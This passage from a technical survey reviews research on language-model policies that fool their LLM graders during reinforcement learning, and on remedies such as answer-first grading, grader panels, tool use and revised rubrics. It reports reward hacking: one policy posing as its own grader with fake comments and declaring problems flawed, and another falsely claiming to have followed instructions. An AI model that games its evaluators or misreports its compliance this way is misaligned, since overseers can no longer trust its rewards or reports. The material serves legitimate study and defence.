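After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the grader. By 30% of the way into training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The grader's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

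When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the policy fooled it sooner. The distance view predicts this, but it could also be because a weaker grader is worse at judging. Every comparison of graders in the paper used the same starting policy, so the grader's ability and its distance from the policy always changed together.

#### Twelve pairings of policy and grader

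To separate the two, an experiment has to vary both models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school math problems, using eight graders from four model families in twelve policy-grader pairings. The graders saw the solution but no reference answer or rubric, and replied with a single "Yes" or "No".

Wang measured how deeply a policy had fooled its grader by comparing the share of wrong answers the grader accepted before training ($F_0$) with the share it accepted later ($F$):

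$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later, so $h$ was 0.31/0.84, or about 0.37. If a grader ends up accepting everything, $h$ is 1.

The grader's *discrimination* is the probability, measured before training, that it scores a right answer above a wrong one. Wang defined the grader's lead over the policy as the log-odds of this probability minus the log-odds that the policy solves a problem. If the lead determined how soon the policy learned to fool the grader, then in each of two comparisons chosen in advance, the grader-policy pair with the larger lead should have taken at least as long to reach that point.

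| Policy | Qwen grader | Grader's lead | Discrimination | Steps until $h$ reached 0.3 | Later value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one comparison and the last two form another. In both, the policy learned to fool the grader with the larger lead sooner, and to a greater extent, than the grader with better discrimination.

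Across all twelve pairings, the depth of hacking correlated at −0.69 with the grader's discrimination (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). This favours ability as the explanation, but the intervals overlap so much that Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. More pairings of the same kind might not help much, because lead and discrimination rank the graders in the same order for any one policy. The measures can differ only through the choice of policy, and Wang used only two policies.

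Discrimination doesn't explain all of the differences between graders. With the smaller policy, graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, even though the Llama and OLMo graders had almost the same discrimination.

These were also poor conditions for surpassing a grader. No pairing of policy and grader raised the policy's average accuracy by more than four percentage points, and with the weakest OLMo grader the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The policies got simple errors past their graders rather than learning elaborate tricks. For example, one accepted solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

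Only one of the eight graders was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%. The policy fooled it about as fast as it fooled a grader of its own size. This is weak evidence about graders that are much less capable than their policies, which is the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind. The experiment also used math problems without rubrics. When a rubric gives the grader the answer, it presumably matters less that the policy is better at solving the problems.

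#### Larger policies, same grader

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most relevant test with rubrics, although they designed it for another purpose. They repeated the medical training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policy sizes, and the larger policies ended with better scores from the panel. If a wider gap in ability between policy and grader sped up exploitation, the larger policies should have fooled GPT-4o-mini sooner or more often. But there was only one run for each size, and the paper doesn't report how well GPT-4o-mini answers the questions itself, so it isn't clear that any of the policies was much better at answering them.

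Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with reward models. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score after moving almost the same distance from their starting points, and the reward model overrated them by similar amounts. But they warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for models that were. Wang cites earlier work on simpler agents, in which exploitation sometimes jumped once an agent was capable enough. The policy that posed as its own grader in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues may be an early example of such a jump, since the smaller policies in Wang's experiment did nothing similar.

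Even if the grader's ability matters most, measuring it before training may not show which grader will produce the better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that chose the better of two stories. Some graders reasoned before choosing and others answered at once. The reasoning graders were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human stories, but the graders that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

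With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With the non-reasoning grader, which answered immediately, it peaked at 961. These ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, so they may not match what careful readers would prefer. The two kinds of grader were also trained differently. Increasing the size of the non-reasoning grader continued to help even when it was larger than the policy. A grader's accuracy on ordinary stories did not predict how well it would judge stories written to get high scores from it.

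## What keeps a grader useful as the policy improves?

A stronger grader is harder to fool, but when the policy is already among the best models, there is no much stronger grader to use. Researchers have therefore tried to get better grading from the graders they have by making them work out their own answers, combining several of them, giving them tools and changing the rubrics they apply. One method uses no grader. Some of these remedies raise the level a policy can reach through training, while others only delay the point at which it learns to fool its grader.

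### Making the grader answer first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems without a rubric or reference answers. In each round, a model wrote four answers to every question and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

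After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model still answered only about 20% of the test questions correctly, but as a grader it accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and the grader accepted 91% of them, up from 65% before training. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the change. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the grader was no more lenient than before. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none.

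Telling the grader to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, helped only a little. On a smaller set of questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as right only if the two matched. The grader accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers this way, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When it solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

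The grader could evidently solve most of these problems but made little use of that ability when it was shown an answer. The token limit for reasoning may also have mattered. In the Gemma experiments, the grader that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that judged a given answer could write only 256.

### The grader's own accuracy becomes the limit

If the policy's answer is wrong, a grader that answers first accepts it only when its own answer is the same, and so also wrong. Let $s$ be the grader's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. The false-positive rate then satisfies

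$$F \le 1 - s$$

The grader has to reach its answer independently of the policy's; otherwise, a persuasive policy could lower $s$. Zhou puts $s$ at about 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model, which gives a bound of 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because the grader and the policy seldom make the same mistake. The rate of 0.719 is about ten times the bound, so the grader can't have been solving the problems independently, despite being instructed to.

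Under the same rule, the grader can't reward a right answer to a problem it gets wrong. If its answer were the full 780 milliequivalents for the man with acidosis, it would reject an answer recommending 150 and accept one that repeated the mistake.

The policy can still become more reliable than its grader. Suppose the grader answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. The right answer then earns 0.6 on average and the wrong one 0.4, so training moves the policy towards always giving the right answer. If the percentages are reversed, training moves it towards the wrong one. On the training questions, this reward can therefore make the policy about as accurate as the grader's majority vote. To do better than that, the policy would have to generalise better than its grader.

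Having a grader write its own solution before grading doesn't help if the grader can't solve the problems. Zhou had graders select from sixteen programs for each of 120 coding problems, then ran unit tests on the selected programs. With an 8-billion-parameter grader, the share of selected programs that the grader accepted was 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Writing a solution first reduced this gap to 23 points, but it widened the gap from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

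Zhou also used the independent answers as the training reward. In three short runs, this prevented the failure, with the grader accepting none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The method also needs a final answer that the grader can match exactly, which a page of medical advice doesn't have. A rubric that states the correct dose also gives the grader an independent answer, but that answer's accuracy depends on the rubric's author.

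### Why several graders make the same mistakes

Combining graders would help a great deal if they made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

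The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. The formula for the number of independent criteria in a rubric also works for graders, and it gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Because their errors were correlated, the nine graders were equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of the sentences.

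Panels are still sometimes useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders, but together they beat every individual combination. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But using different families doesn't eliminate shared errors. The ten graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and none of model family, prompt style or training seed fully explained the errors they shared.

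These figures come from fixed answers, and training makes shared errors more common. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three graders accepts 80% of those and 10% of the others. Each grader then accepts 45% of the wrong answers. All three accept the same wrong answer about 26% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, because each is more likely to accept the convincing ones. Once the policy has learned to make all its wrong answers convincing, all three graders accept 51% of them.

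Zhou found this pattern with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders that accepted an answer only if all three did. As the policy trained against the panel, the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger grader not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. A panel starts with fewer false acceptances than most of its members, but this experiment suggests that it can at best delay the failure if all the graders respond to the same signs of a good answer.

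### Letting the grader run programs

Language models are often bad at counting, even when they understand what to count. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for an answer containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and another had 13. A grader that only read the answers chose the wrong one in all six comparisons. Liu and Wang's grader, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run Python, counted the letters and chose correctly every time.

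Qwen2.5-7B policies were trained with several graders and tested on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check exactly. The untrained policy fully complied with 72.1% of the prompts. Training with the grader that ran programs raised this to 76.0%, while training with an 8-billion-parameter grader that only read the answers lowered it to 63.4%.

The policy trained with the reading grader learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 answers, while the untrained policy did so once. The trained policy also gained 9.1 points on a test in which a model picks the better chat answer, but only 2.5 points after correcting for style.

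Programs probably don't explain the whole difference. A policy trained with another 8-billion-parameter reading grader improved slightly over the untrained policy and made almost no claims of compliance. Liu and Wang's grader also wrote different rubrics and scored answers one at a time, while the two reading graders compared answers in pairs.

Tools help a grader stay accurate as the policy improves on criteria that a program can check, because a word count is correct however persuasive the answer is. Other criteria still depend on the grader's own reading. For example, a program could confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, but not whether an answer gives a medically sound reason for starting with a smaller dose.

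### Rubrics that change with the policy

A rubric written before training can't cover faults that appear only later or strengths its author didn't expect. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example rubric about a test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky, but gives no extra credit for saying that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

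The method adds criteria at every training step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the differences between them into new criteria. Its instructions forbid criteria about anything that neither answer contains. A grader then applies the old and new criteria together.

The argument for doing this starts from the criteria that the rubric lacks. Suppose their weights add up to $W$ in absolute value. The true reward for an answer then differs from the rubric's reward by at most $W$, and the training gradients differ by at most

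$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le W\sqrt{E\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives its answer. Adding a missing criterion reduces $W$ and tightens the bound, but only if the criterion belongs in a true account of quality. o3-mini has to decide that, so its judgement becomes part of the limit. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests that include GPQA and two comparisons of chat answers.

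A fixed rubric can also stop separating answers once the policy meets most of its criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with changing rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that alternated between answering questions and learning to write rubrics on a fixed schedule, as in *EvoLM*. The model gave eight answers to each question. All eight earned the same reward for 27% of questions at step 600 and 44% by step 1,000, so the policy learned nothing from those answers.

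When such ties occur, their own method skips the group if its answers are nearly identical. If the answers differ but their rewards barely do, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate them. In the later stages of training, about 22–25% of groups still had identical rewards.

The policy trained with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter grader averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. A policy trained on the fixed schedule averaged 71.3, and one trained with rubrics by the much stronger GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the policies improved.

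One weakness of the method is that the old rubric decides which of the two saved answers counts as better, with an arbitrary rule to break ties. A new rubric can therefore be rewarded for widening a mistaken preference. On two outside tests of graders, the new rubrics still picked the better answer about three percentage points more often than those from the fixed schedule, so the mistakes did not dominate. New criteria can raise the ceiling when they identify real differences in quality, but a method that rewards only differences in score cannot guarantee that they do.

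### Charging for unnecessary content

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) independently tested online rubrics on the problem of medical answers that keep getting longer. The paper describes the ordinary rubric reward as recall, since it measures how much of the desired content an answer includes. Its reward adds precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

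To judge what is necessary, the grader matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. A sentence counts as necessary if its credits reach a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader also checks whether each sentence is true. The simplest version of the reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

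$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and earns 60% of the rubric's points. Adding ten more sentences, only one of them useful, might raise its share of the points to 70%. The ordinary reward would go up, but precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 and the combined reward from 0.55 to 0.42.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and several others, using the same grader each time. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's, without seeing a rubric.

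| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Length relative to untrained | Preferred to untrained, medical test | Preferred to untrained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and truth | 37.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Online rubrics | 38.7% | 3.6 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
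| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The untrained policy's coverage was 22.6%. Online rubrics improved on the ordinary reward, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the untrained policy most of the time. Rewarding precision reversed that preference and kept most of the gain in coverage. Asking the grader only whether the new answer was better than the untrained policy's answer worked nearly as well, but gave less coverage.

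GPT-5.4 compared the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour short answers. With different instructions, it preferred the policy trained for precision even more often, in 85% and 89% of comparisons, so the gain doesn't depend on the original instructions. The method still relies on the grader's knowledge to tell true sentences from false ones. GPT-5.4 rated the trained policy's answers about as factually correct as the untrained policy's, so the reward seems to have prevented the usual decline in accuracy without making the policy more knowledgeable.

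### Criteria that must hold together

When a reward adds up separate criteria, a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a parent who writes "My baby has a fever". A policy trained on an ordinary rubric replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

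The paper proposes *protocol-level rubrics*, which sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and these probabilities are independent, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward at the rate

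$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i} = v \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where $v$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers its other criteria. Take a group of three criteria that carries 40% of the weight. Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 adds 0.010 to the reward if the other two probabilities are 0.5, and 0.032 if they are 0.9. The policy gains most by completing a group that it has nearly finished. Under a sum with equal weights, the increase would be 0.013 in both cases.

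The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies with the same grader but different ways of combining the criteria. They measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific criteria and appropriateness with a set of physicians' criteria that they kept out of training.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
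| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single rating of the whole rubric, which Gunjal and colleagues had also found to work best, did as well as the new rubrics. The improvement seems to come from no longer adding up criteria one by one. Larger groups have a drawback, however. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, the answers within about two-thirds of the sampled sets earned identical rewards.

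All the trained policies in the table still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, so protocol-level rubrics reduced the damage without removing it. The groups' points are still added together, so extra material can still raise the score. On MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key, the ordinary reward lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while the protocol-level rubric left it at 65.1%, preserving what the policy knew without adding to it. A model that only imitated the example answers released with the medical rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than any of the policies in the table.

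### Training on a rubric without a grader

A model usually scores much higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric first. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of medical questions rose from 33% to 78% when it was shown the rubrics. Across four models in medicine and science, the increase was 31 to 46 points. The paper's method uses this difference to train the model without a grader.

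It starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the question and the rubric, and reads the student's answer token by token. At each point, both copies give a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a question $x$, a rubric $C$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the student minimises

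$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D\bigl(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mahmoud and colleagues had used a similar comparison, the self-internalization gap, only as a warning sign.

Self-distillation performed about as well as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, raising scores by 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science questions, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. It also did less harm to accuracy. In an audit of health answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model counted about 5 false claims per answer before training, 9 after self-distillation and 17 after GRPO. The increase from 5 to 9 suggests that a rubric can lead a model to say too much even when no grader rewards it.

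This method has no grader to surpass, but the frozen teacher limits how good the student can get. At best, the student learns to write without the rubric what the teacher writes with it. For Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, that means a score of about 78%. On new questions, the students recovered only about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science. A likely reason is that much of a rubric's content applies to only one question, so it helps little on new ones.

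A good grader can still add something that the model doesn't get from reading the rubric. When Rezaei and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini, GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B reached 39.2% on science questions, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation, and the two methods tied on medical questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that self-distillation from rubrics left both sizes of Qwen3 below their untrained averages on seven benchmarks, and attributes this to a tighter limit on the length of the training answers.
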